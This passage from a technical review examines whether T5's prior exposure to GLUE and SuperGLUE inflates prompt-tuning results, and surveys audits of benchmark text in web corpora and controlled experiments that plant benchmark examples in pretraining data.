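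But exposure is probably not the main reason the SuperGLUE gap closed. Raffel and colleagues trained one set of adapters on all the SuperGLUE tasks together, which is hard for a method with limited capacity, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a separate set for each task. *Delta Tuning* also used one set per task, on LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base, and its adapters came within about two points of full fine-tuning on RTE and MNLI and about three on BoolQ. Exposure therefore seems to help adapters by at most two or three points relative to full fine-tuning, which is less than it seems to help soft prompts. This estimate again comes from studies with different settings.

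### Failures on familiar tasks, successes on new ones

If exposure makes prompting easy, plain prompt tuning should do well on every GLUE task with the original T5. It does not. In *ATTEMPT* it scored 10.6 on CoLA and 54.7 on RTE, compared with 61.8 and 71.9 for full fine-tuning. These prompts probably made the model give the same answer every time. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.14 and an F1 score of 81.05 on MRPC, identical for prompts with two different starting points. Their MRPC test set has 204 pairs, so the accuracy corresponds to 139 correct answers. A model that always answers "equivalent" when 139 of the 204 pairs are equivalent has an F1 score of

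2 × 139 / (204 + 139) = 0.8105

which is exactly the reported figure.

Longer training removed many of these failures, which weakens them as evidence against the objection. Shi and Lipani repeated plain prompt tuning on the original T5 Base, searched for good learning rates and trained for up to 300,000 steps. Scores rose from 10.6 to 60.7 on CoLA, from 54.7 to 78.8 on RTE and from 68.1 to 90.1 on MRPC. BoolQ and WiC stayed low, at 63.7 and 50.8, but Razdaibiedina and colleagues succeeded on both with ten vectors. For each conspicuous failure in *ATTEMPT*, at least one other group found a much better plain prompt on the same checkpoint.

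With the longer training, plain prompt tuning averaged 84.8 on GLUE, almost the same as the 84.9 that Shi and Lipani quote for full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had found a gap of 4.1 points between the two methods on LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base. The gap closed on the exposed checkpoint, as the theory of prompts would predict. The comparison somewhat favors prompt tuning, because the full fine-tuning score came from the shorter training in *ATTEMPT*, where full fine-tuning reached only 71.9 on RTE.

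Datasets that were not part of T5's labelled pretraining provide another test. *ATTEMPT* uses eight, though most are closely related to a dataset that was included. The scores below are for the Base model.

| Dataset | Related task in T5's pretraining | Plain prompt tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment of reviews) | SST-2 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| SciTail (entailment in science) | MNLI | 87.9 | 95.8 |
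| PAWS (paraphrases) | QQP | 55.8 | 94.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | WSC | 49.6 | 61.9 |
| Four question-answering sets, average | SQuAD | 69.4 | 74.7 |

The Yelp result fits the idea that an exposed model can reuse a skill on new text, since T5 had learned to judge sentiment from film reviews. Plain prompt tuning did poorly on PAWS, a task T5 had not trained on, but the model could do it. When Asai and colleagues started the prompt from one tuned on a related dataset, a method called SPoT, it scored 91.1. The frozen weights and the form of the prompt were the same, so the plain run had failed to find the right prompt.

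Shi and Lipani retrained plain prompts on GLUE and SuperGLUE but copied the old baselines for the new datasets. Their method leads plain prompt tuning by 14.2 points on Yelp, SciTail, PAWS and WinoGrande, and PAWS accounts for 9.5 of those points. If longer training would have improved the plain prompts' result on PAWS as it did on CoLA, most of that lead would disappear. Because the baselines were copied, no paper in this group compares well-trained plain prompts on familiar and new tasks using the Base model.

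Tang and colleagues provide a small comparison of that kind with the three-billion-parameter T5. They tuned prompts on two tasks from T5's pretraining and four new ones, and compared them with LoRA:

| Dataset | In T5's labelled pretraining | Plain prompt tuning | LoRA | LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | yes | 90.7 | 91.3 | 0.6 |
| ReCoRD | yes | 72.9 | 72.8 | −0.1 |
| Natural Questions | no | 77.5 | 80.6 | 3.1 |
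| HotpotQA | no | 80.8 | 82.6 | 1.8 |
| SearchQA | no | 84.5 | 87.1 | 2.6 |
| NewsQA | no | 67.7 | 69.5 | 1.8 |

Plain prompt tuning kept up with LoRA on the tasks T5 had seen but fell about two points behind on the four it had not. This gap would appear if prior exposure inflated prompt tuning's scores more than LoRA's. The evidence is only suggestive, because all four new tasks are question answering and may suit LoRA better. The pattern also does not appear in the Base model, where the LoRA scores that Tang and colleagues quote for the same four datasets average 66.0, compared with 69.4 for plain prompt tuning.

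The newer prompt methods look less impressive away from T5. On the original T5 Base, ADePT beat full fine-tuning on both GLUE (86.6 against 84.9) and SuperGLUE (77.4 against 73.9). With Llama 3 8B on a set of Python programming problems, ADePT solved 43 per cent, LoRA 49 per cent and plain prompt tuning 18 per cent. Tang and colleagues report that they could not get ADePT or DePT to train successfully on school mathematics problems with that model. The task, the model and its size all changed, so prior exposure is only one possible reason for the difference.

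Some of the leads on the original T5 are also too small to need an explanation. ADePT beat DePT by 0.9 points on SuperGLUE, and 0.7 of that comes from CB, where ADePT scored 96.4 and DePT scored 92.9. The CB test set these papers use has 28 questions, so the two methods differ by a single answer on it.

### The experiment that would separate the causes

Published scores already exist for some combinations of method and checkpoint. The averages below cover BoolQ, CB, COPA, MultiRC, RTE and WiC, and all the prompts have ten vectors. The scores for plain and residual prompts on the original T5 come from Razdaibiedina and colleagues. The other scores come from SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues, who ran SuperPos on the original T5 without dropout.

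| Method | Original T5 Base | LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base, with dropout | LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base, without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt tuning | 67.1 | 28.0 | 33.2 |
| Residual Prompt Tuning | 68.7 | 52.0 | 63.1 |
| SuperPos | 75.2 | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | no comparable score | 66.5 | not tested |

The three prompt methods rank in the same order on both checkpoints, but the gaps between them differ. Residual Prompt Tuning leads plain prompt tuning by about 1.5 points on the original T5 and by 24 to 30 points on the other checkpoint. The weakest method has the most to gain from the original T5's prior exposure to the tasks, so results on that checkpoint make the methods look more alike than they are and hide how often plain prompt tuning fails. At least some of the difference between the checkpoints comes from scoring invalid labels as zero and from different learning rates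 and training lengths.

The two models also differ in architecture, dropout and LM adaptation, any of which might affect how well a frozen model responds to a prompt. The grid therefore cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effects of these differences.

A conclusive experiment would hold all of this constant. It would pretrain two models with the same architecture, dropout setting and number of steps, one on web text and the labelled mixture and the other on web text alone. It would then adapt both with full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and each of the prompt methods, giving every combination the same budget for finding good settings. For a prompt method, the quantity of interest is

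D = (prompt score, exposed − prompt score, unexposed) − (full fine-tuning score, exposed − full fine-tuning score, unexposed)

D is the number of points by which prior exposure raises the other method's score more than full fine-tuning's. If D is larger than full fine-tuning's lead on the unexposed model, the ranking reverses on the exposed one. The SuperPos results give an estimate of four or five points for D, but that estimate uses the gain for full fine-tuning from Raffel and colleagues and assumes that the differences in architecture do not matter.

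Comparing two models would not separate the effect of knowing the tasks from that of learning to give short answers to complete inputs. The labelled mixture teaches both, and the second helps with prompting on any task. To separate them, the experimenter could train a third model on translation, summarisation and other labelled data, but on nothing from GLUE, SuperGLUE or closely related datasets. If it responded to prompts as well as the fully exposed model, the benefit would come from learning to answer rather than from knowing the tasks. The experimenter would also have to report invalid answers separately from wrong ones, since either can produce a score of zero.

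None of these papers runs that experiment. The two 220-million-parameter models that Raffel and colleagues pretrained would be a good start, and tasks outside the mixture, such as PAWS and SearchQA, would serve as a check. If the prompts' advantage comes from knowledge of the benchmark tasks, it should be large on RTE and CB, smaller on PAWS, which resembles QQP, and close to zero on a task unlike anything in the mixture.

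## Benchmark text in web corpora, and how clean a clean checkpoint is

T5.1.1 serves as the unexposed model in comparisons with the original T5 because Google pretrained it only on web text. But many sentences in GLUE and SuperGLUE came from public websites, and people have since uploaded copies of the datasets, so a web crawl can include benchmark text without anyone intending it. How much this weakens T5.1.1 as a control depends on the amount of benchmark text in its pretraining data and, above all, on whether the labels were included.

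### How an overlap search works

Developers usually look for benchmark text in training data by searching for shared *n-grams*, sequences of *n* consecutive words. Brown and colleagues describe their search in an appendix to the GPT-3 paper. They ignored capital letters and punctuation, and chose *n* separately for each dataset so that about 95 per cent of its examples had at least *n* words. For ordinary text they kept *n* between 8 and 13. They called an example dirty if any of its n-grams also appeared in a training document, and clean otherwise. They then compared the model's score on the clean examples with its score on the whole dataset. A clearly lower score on the clean examples would suggest that memorised text had helped.

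Such a search would miss a web page that quotes only the premise of the COPA item about the shadow, "My body cast a shadow over the grass". The premise and its two alternatives have 16 words in total. For COPA, *n* was 9, which gives eight sequences if the three texts are joined, and every sequence runs past the end of the premise. The first is "my body cast a shadow over the grass the". The search would also miss a page that paraphrases the whole item.

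The search also ignores labels, so it does not distinguish a page that gives the answer from one that does not. If a website stores questions and answers in separate files, the search can find only the questions, although a model trained on both files might in principle connect them.

Tasks built on existing texts cause the opposite error, because a 13-word match between a BoolQ passage and its source article can flag a question that has never been on the web. Brown and colleagues' search flagged more than 90 per cent of the examples in three other reading-comprehension datasets. In every match they inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers.

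A smaller *n* catches more edited copies but also more coincidental matches. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a search for shared 8-word sequences flagged so much of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, that the effect on scores could not be estimated well. The same analysis classed 52 per cent of another dataset, Natural Questions, as contaminated but found almost no effect on performance. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared several ways of measuring overlap and found none that worked best for every dataset and model.

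### GPT-3 and SuperGLUE

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data before training. Wherever their code found a 13-word sequence from a development or test set, it cut out the sequence and a 200-character window around it. It discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters and dropped any document split into more than ten pieces. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered this only when they measured the remaining overlap, and by then retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much.

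For SuperGLUE's development sets, the search gave these results:

| Task | Examples flagged | GPT-3's score on flagged examples | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 61% | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | 60% | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| MultiRC | 59% | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| WSC | 40% | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| WiC | 8% | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 8% | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| CB | 7% | 100.0 | 78.8 |
| COPA | 3% | 100.0 | 92.8 |

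The three tasks with the most flagged examples all ask about a passage, so many of these matches are probably with the source text alone. On BoolQ and MultiRC, GPT-3 scored slightly lower on the flagged examples than on the others. Its perfect scores on the flagged CB and COPA examples look more suspicious, but there are only four such examples in CB and three in COPA. Leaving out the four CB examples lowers the score from 80.4 to 78.8, a drop smaller than the value of one question.

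ReCoRD is the only task where the difference is hard to attribute to chance, since a gap of 2.1 points on 10,000 questions is about three standard errors. Even this gap may not be due to memorisation, because news stories that other websites have copied may be easier. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the clean examples may differ from the rest in difficulty. To check, they looked at much smaller models, which can memorise less, and found no noticeable difference in how the scores shifted. This suggests that memorisation plays little part in most of the shifts.

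GPT-3's training data did contain copies of 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas, the older pronoun puzzles on which SuperGLUE's WSC is modelled. The copies were in a different format from the one used to test GPT-3. Leaving out the flagged puzzles lowered its score from 88.6 to 86.2.

The audit probably overstates how much benchmark text GPT-3 saw, because Brown and colleagues searched the whole corpus, but GPT-3 trained on only 40 per cent of the filtered web documents. The search also covered only development and test sets, a more serious limitation for judging transfer methods because it would have missed task exposure through the training splits.

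### Inputs and labels in C4

Google pretrained T5.1.1 on C4, a corpus of about 156 billion tokens filtered from a single web crawl of April 2019. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of GLUE's test inputs, ignoring capitalization and punctuation and checking each part of an item separately. The share they found ranged from 1.8 per cent of QNLI's questions to 53.6 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences paired with them. C4 also contained 14.4 per cent of CoLA's test sentences, 11.0 per cent of SST-2's and 2.4 per cent of BoolQ's inputs.

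None of these matches includes a label. For QNLI, a model may have read the Wikipedia sentence many times without seeing the question or the answer. Dodge and colleagues consider unlabelled training inputs generally harmless for classification tasks, but warn that they could make few-shot and zero-shot results misleading.

To look for labels, Dodge and colleagues first found copies of many GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets on GitHub. They then searched the unfiltered crawl behind C4 for selected phrases from these copies and read the matching pages. None of the pages was a copy of a dataset, and they conclude that the crawl contains no labelled examples from standard classification benchmarks. This is a strong conclusion to draw from such a search, which could easily miss a copy that did not contain the selected phrases.

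C4's filters make a labelled copy even less likely. They delete every line that does not end in a full stop or similar punctuation mark. Datasets often come as tables with one example per row, and the filters would delete a row that ends in a label such as "entailment" or "1". A row that starts with the label could survive. The crawl's date also makes labelled copies less likely, because BoolQ and SuperGLUE itself only came out in 2019 and had little time to spread before the crawl.

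Even if a labelled copy got through, T5.1.1 would have seen it far less often than the original T5 saw its labelled examples. T5.1.1 trained on about a trillion tokens, enough to go through C4 six or seven times. By the earlier estimate, the original T5 saw each labelled example about 300 times at Base size but only about 15 times at 11B, so the difference would be smaller for the 11B model.

### Whole items in four corpora

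In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test, counting a test item as contaminated only if all its input texts appeared in the same document. Such a document is more likely to be a copy of the dataset than one that contains only a single matching sentence, which could appear anywhere. For the same reason, they excluded tasks with a single input, such as SST-2. They ignored labels because different copies can write the same label differently, for example as "entailment" or "0".

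They ran the test on 82 datasets and four corpora, including C4, the Pile (a mixed collection often used for open models) and RedPajama (an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA). The table shows their results beside the separate matches Dodge and colleagues found. All figures are percentages of the test items.

| Task | First text in C4 | Second text in C4 | Both in one C4 document | Both in one Pile document | Both in one RedPajama document |
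|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 15.2 | 14.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| QNLI | 1.8 | 53.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| STS-B | 18.3 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| MRPC | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| RTE | 6.0 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67.5 |
| CB | – | – | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| COPA | – | – | 0.6 | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| WiC | – | – | 64.4 | 18.6 | 60.2 |
| MultiRC | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReCoRD | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

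On most tasks, C4 contains few complete items, even where it contains many of their individual sentences. It contains no complete items from MultiRC or ReCoRD, although the search for GPT-3 flagged about 60 per cent of their development examples. The corpora and splits differ, but we would expect this result if the GPT-3 search had matched only the passages.

RedPajama, by contrast, contains every COPA test item and two thirds of those in RTE. GitHub is a likely source, because Dodge and colleagues had found test files for both tasks there and RedPajama includes GitHub data. Elazar and colleagues did not check whether the answers appear alongside the test items.

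WiC is the exception in C4, at 64.4 per cent, but these matches need not come from copies of the dataset. WiC takes most of its snippets from dictionaries, which often put two examples for the same word on one page and group them by sense, so the page can also reveal the answer. However, there is little sign that models benefit. GPT-3 scored about the same as guessing, although the overlap search run for GPT-3 flagged only 8 per cent of WiC, since a 13-word match usually requires the two snippets to be adjacent. LM-adapted T5.1.1 Base reached only 67.6 with a SuperPos prompt tuned on WiC's full training set.

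Elazar and colleagues conclude that GLUE and SuperGLUE are unusable for fair evaluation because their items appear in corpora such as C4 and RedPajama. That is reasonable for COPA and RTE when the model was trained on RedPajama. It goes too far for C4, where WiC is the only GLUE or SuperGLUE task in the table with more than 4 per cent contamination. Their method can miss contamination, however, because changing a single word in an item prevents a match.

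T5.1.1 was therefore pretrained on some benchmark text, but there is no evidence that it was trained on the labels. Stray test sentences do not teach the model a skill that a soft prompt could use. They may make the model better at predicting those sentences, but this applies to every method that starts from the checkpoint. None of these audits compared transfer methods, so this is an inference. Still, T5.1.1 looks clean enough to serve as a control for the original T5.

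### T5.1.1 as the fair baseline

Some researchers chose T5.1.1 to avoid an unfair comparison. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) studied how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining a model can get from artificial data, such as strings of symbols from which it must remove duplicates. One of their six test tasks used 10,000 news articles and summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. The original T5 had already trained on all of the roughly 290,000 articles in that dataset, so they used T5.1.1 as the ordinary pretrained model for this task.

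They kept the original T5 for the other five tasks, including SQuAD, although SQuAD was also part of its labelled pretraining. This matters because they measured the benefit of artificial data as a fraction:

(artificial − random) / (ordinary − random)

Each term is a score after fine-tuning, and "random" refers to a model with no pretraining. With the best artificial data tested, the result on SQuAD was (50.4 − 17.2) / (77.5 − 17.2), or 55 per cent. If exposure to SQuAD had added five points to the ordinary model's score of 77.5, the true figure would be 60 per cent, and the exposed baseline would have made the artificial data look less useful than they are.

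An unexposed baseline can distort a comparison in the other direction. In *DIONYSUS*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) pretrained a model to summarise dialogues and tested it on six datasets without further training. They chose T5.1.1 as a baseline because, they said, the original T5's pretraining data overlap with the test sets of downstream tasks. Google had in fact mixed in training splits, and the only summarisation data among them were news articles rather than dialogues. But the original T5 had been trained to write summaries, while T5.1.1 had been trained only to fill gaps in text.

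T5.1.1 averaged 11.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words a summary shares with a human one. PEGASUS, a model pretrained to pick out important sentences, scored 24.5, and DIONYSUS scored 29.7. Much of DIONYSUS's lead over T5.1.1 may therefore come from having learned what form the output should take. Unlike T5.1.1, DIONYSUS also had indirect exposure to labelled summaries, because it learned from summaries written by a helper model that Li and colleagues had trained on labelled dialogue summaries. They suggest that the similarity between those data and SAMSum, one of the test sets, may explain the especially large gain there (41.3 against 9.6 for T5.1.1). PEGASUS is the more informative comparison in this case.

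An unexposed checkpoint is close to essential for studying how tasks affect one another. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, fine-tuned T5 on GLUE's tasks separately and together. They describe their starting model as pretrained on C4, which fits T5.1.1 better than the original T5. Training on all the tasks together raised the RTE score from 59.3 to 68.5. Much of this gain could have disappeared on the original T5, because the model tuned only on RTE would have started from weights already trained on all the other tasks.

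### Pile-T5 as another clean checkpoint

In *Pile-T5* (2024), the research group EleutherAI introduced a newer alternative, trained on the Pile with T5's gap-filling objective. The final version saw two trillion tokens, twice as many as T5.1.1. EleutherAI also released a checkpoint for every 10,000 steps, so researchers can choose one with the same amount of training as T5.1.1. These are the average SuperGLUE scores after full fine-tuning:

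| Size | T5.1.1 | Pile-T5, 1 trillion tokens | Pile-T5, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 71.3 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Large | 81.1 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| XL | 81.8 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| XXL | 82.4 | 87.1 | 90.1 |

Pile-T5 is ahead of T5.1.1 at every size except Large, where EleutherAI suspects a training bug and advises caution. But the T5.1.1 scores for the bigger models look too low. Lester and colleagues averaged 90.5 by tuning only prompts on the frozen LM-adapted T5.1.1 XXL, eight points more than EleutherAI got by fine-tuning all of T5.1.1 XXL. EleutherAI's XXL baseline also did worse than its XL on MultiRC (75.2 against 84.0 F1), which suggests the run went badly. A weak baseline probably explains part of Pile-T5's lead at XXL.

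Extra benchmark text in the Pile does not seem to explain Pile-T5's lead either. Pile-T5 XL beat T5.1.1 XL by 12 points on COPA, yet only 1.2 per cent of COPA's test items appear in the Pile, against 0.6 per cent in C4. It led by 14 points on WSC, but the two corpora contain similar shares of the older Winograd puzzles (32 and 29 per cent). C4 contains more than three times as much of WiC as the Pile does, but T5.1.1 scored lower than the final Pile-T5 on WiC at every size except Large. These figures cover only test items, so they cannot rule out labelled training examples in the Pile.

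Pile-T5 would be useful for checking whether a result depends on C4. It was pretrained without a labelled mixture, and its training text and tokenizer are different. But EleutherAI tested it only with full fine-tuning. Like T5.1.1, Pile-T5 was trained only to fill gaps, so it would probably need LM adaptation before prompt tuning worked well on the smaller sizes.

### Base models in 2026

C4 is relatively clean, but newer training data may not be. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that contamination tends to be greater in larger and newer corpora. In DCLM-baseline, a web corpus with text up to 2022, it found that 27.7 per cent of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, was contaminated. Reading-comprehension sets such as SQuAD, from which QNLI derives, had high contamination rates in every corpus, while some newer mathematics and coding benchmarks were still fairly clean.

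Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November study, looked for such traces in four public base models (models released before any training as assistants). It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, as in an ordinary few-shot test, but let it keep writing after the answer. A base model normally goes on to invent another question in the same format, but some of these models wrote out the next questions in the test set, in order and with the right answers.

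In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a HumanEval programming problem and then reproduced the next four, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. They accepted no paraphrases and did not count text that was already in the prompt. This avoids a weakness of older tests, which supply the first half of a question and ask the model to finish it.

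By this measure, ERNIE leaked 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, 85.4 per cent of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1 per cent of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8 per cent of HumanEval. The other two models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, leaked 9.1 and 6.7 per cent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The study then recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Tencent 1.3.

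The change in ranking depends heavily on this penalty. A model might have solved some leaked items anyway, but the Anti-Hack score gives it no credit for them. Brown and colleagues' approach, scoring the model only on the remaining items, gives a very different picture. If a share ℓ of the items leaked, accuracy on the rest is the Anti-Hack score divided by 1 − ℓ. For ERNIE this gives:

| Benchmark | Leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the remaining items |
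|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

ERNIE did almost as well on the items it did not reproduce word for word. It may have trained on those too, so these figures are probably too generous. But they show that the drop to 3.7 on HumanEval reflects how many items leaked rather than how well the model can program. The leak is well established, but its effect on the scores is much less certain.

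None of the 20 benchmarks belongs to GLUE or SuperGLUE. The most similar is WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles in the style of WSC. All four models "leaked" between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of it. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often write the other without having seen it. The study therefore discounts these matches. The same caution would apply if the method were extended to the Winograd puzzles, which also come in pairs.

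The study concludes that researchers can no longer assume a public base model is a clean starting point. This matters because new transfer methods are often tested on these models. But the study searched only for test items. To find the kind of exposure the original T5 had, researchers would have to run the same search on the training splits. Even then, finding nothing would not prove that a model was unexposed, because it may have learned a task thoroughly without being able to reproduce the examples.

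### Instruction data before the end of pretraining

Developers can also add these tasks to a base model's training data on purpose. Flan, a public collection of tasks rewritten as instructions, includes BoolQ and RTE, according to EleutherAI's description of its own experiments with Flan. Developers can use such a collection after pretraining, to turn a base model into an assistant. They can also mix it into the last part of pretraining, which gives the base model the same kind of exposure that the original T5 had.

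A checkpoint called "pretrained" or "base" may have learned from more than web text. An audit of the web corpus will not detect instruction data that developers added from another source. Removing test items from the instruction data still leaves the training examples, which can teach the task. To judge a few-shot or prompt-tuning result on a base model, readers need to know which labelled datasets, and which splits of them, were used at every stage of training.

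## Experiments that plant benchmark examples in the training data

An overlap audit can show that benchmark text was in the training data, but not how much it raised the score. To measure that, researchers deliberately add some benchmark examples to the training data and leave others out. If they choose the examples at random, the two groups should be equally difficult, so a gap in accuracy between them shows the effect of exposure.

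### Memorization and exploitation

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) ran an early controlled experiment of this kind. They pretrained BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, on English Wikipedia mixed with examples from SST-5, a film-review task like SST-2 but with five grades of sentiment. They drew three sets of 1,000 examples: a training set, a "seen" test set and an "unseen" test set. They added the first two to the corpus, writing each example as a sentence followed by its label, and left out the third. They then fine-tuned the model on the training set and tested it on both test sets.

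This gives two measurements, each a difference in accuracy between seen and unseen examples:

- memorization is the difference in how often the pretrained model fills in a hidden label correctly, before any fine-tuning
- exploitation is the difference in accuracy on the task itself, after fine-tuning

The results for the smaller model, BERT-base, show how far apart the two can be:

| Condition | Memorization (points) | Exploitation (points) |
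|---|---|---|
| 200 copies, 60 million tokens of Wikipedia | 60 | almost 40 |
| 100 copies, 600 million tokens of Wikipedia | 15 | under 1 |
| 100 copies, training batches of two | 49 | 14 |
| 100 copies, all in the first third of pretraining | lower than exploitation | up to 17 |
| 100 copies, all in the last third | fairly high | none |

More copies raised both memorization and exploitation. BERT hides only about 15 per cent of the tokens, so 100 copies of an example train the model on its label about 15 times. When Magar and Schwartz hid the label more often, both measures also rose. They also tested the effect of repeating the corpus during training. When training started from the published BERT-base, ten copies gave 2.1 points of exploitation after one pass through the data and 6.9 after five, close to the 7.7 points from 50 copies and one pass. An audit that counts copies in a corpus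 can therefore understate exposure if training repeats the corpus.

Model size had a less regular effect. BERT-large almost always memorized more than BERT-base. In BERT-base, exploitation was two to six points with little Wikipedia text and shrank as the amount of text increased. In BERT-large, it appeared at 300 million tokens and rose to between two and four points with more text.

The effect of position is partly due to the learning rate, which BERT's schedule lowers steadily after a short warm-up, so late examples change the model less. With a constant rate, examples in the last third produced more memorization and more exploitation. Larger batches reduced both, probably because each example has less influence on the update.

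### How a model can memorize without exploiting

The second row of the table is the most puzzling because the pretrained model had clearly stored some of the labels, but the fine-tuned model hardly benefited. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning BERT for classification normally replaces the layer that predicts missing words with a new output layer, which has to learn the labels from scratch. The old layer can use a stored link between a sentence and its label directly, but the new layer can use it only if the link is also present in the internal vector it receives, and fine-tuning changes that vector too.

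When the examples came early in pretraining, exploitation instead exceeded memorization, so fine-tuning revealed traces of them that the fill-in test had missed. Magar and Schwartz therefore treat their memorization score as a lower bound. Exploitation also varied with the random seed used in fine-tuning, and two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were among the three that performed worst on unseen examples.

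T5 can more easily turn a memorized label into a correct answer, because it uses the same output layer in pretraining and evaluation, and prompt tuning leaves that layer frozen. Magar and Schwartz warn that prompt tuning might exploit memorized labels and make the problem worse, but they did not test this. Their BERT-base models scored only 34 to 37 per cent on unseen SST-5 examples, compared with 45 per cent for the published version, so the sizes of the effects they measured may not carry over to better-trained models.

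### Text alone and text with answers

Those experiments always included the labels. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the labels matter. They pretrained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. One version of the training data had nothing planted, another included the input texts of four benchmarks, and a third included those texts followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. They trained three models on each version and tested them without fine-tuning.

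| Planted material | SST-2 (accuracy) | MMLU (accuracy) | SQuAD (F1) | CNN/Daily Mail (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3 | 22.9 | 9.1 | 24.8 |
| Text only | 54.9 | 23.0 | 9.8 | 26.8 |
| Text, prompt and answer | 51.0 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 28.8 |

On SQuAD and the news summaries, text alone helped a little, and adding the answers helped more. On SST-2, text alone appears to have helped more than text with answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judging sentiment depends mainly on understanding the sentence, and that the prompts and labels may have added noise. But 55.8 per cent of the SST-2 examples they used are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions. A change in the model's preference for one label could explain the differences. The MMLU scores are all below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

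This is one of the few experiments to plant the training split of a GLUE task, SST-2. But Jiang and colleagues tested the model on the same examples, so the result concerns recall, not transfer to new sentences.

They also varied the number of copies from zero to 20. Scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose at first, began to fall at around ten copies and sometimes ended below those of the uncontaminated model. The pattern did not hold for every dataset and is hard to interpret because the scores were so close to chance.

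### Exact recall in newer experiments

Modern benchmarks often require a written solution, and a model must memorize much more to reproduce one than to reproduce a label. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, accuracy stayed near that of models trained with none, but at around 100 copies it jumped towards the maximum.

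The models had learned almost no mathematics from the planted problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording or only the numbers, accuracy fell to between zero and 0.04 per cent, the same as without contamination.

Long solutions are hard to reproduce because one wrong token can lead the rest astray. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a one-token answer 99 per cent of the time but a 400-token solution only about 2 per cent of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). GLUE labels are only a few tokens long, so their length does little to stop a model from reproducing them.

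Accuracy also understates what the models had stored. The loss on the test solutions falls as a model assigns them higher probability, and even one copy in the training data usually lowered it below the limit that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for unlimited training on clean text. They extrapolated that limit from small models, but the result shows that a model can retain something from a single copy without solving more problems.

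Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training split then lowered the loss on the test set if pretraining had included fewer than ten copies of that test set, but raised it if there had been more than ten. In the second case, the model lost memorized solutions faster than it gained general skill. On problems with changed numbers, the same fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. So a method that changes the weights can look harmful on a contaminated benchmark while improving performance on new problems.

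*LeakScale* uses tasks that a model cannot solve through skill. Each of its 2,048 task families has a key and four possible values, and nothing in the task reveals which value belongs to the key, so a model that has not seen the pairing can only guess. For each model and domain, the experiment trains two LoRA adapters, each on the pairings for a different half of the families, so every family has one adapter that has seen its answer and one that has not. Both adapters also train on the same amount of other material, so that the comparison isolates the effect of exposure.

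If a model knows the answer in a share *r* of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is r + (1 − r) / 4. The last column uses this to convert the scores into an approximate share of answers recalled:

| Model and domain | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points | 9% |
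| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points | 6% |

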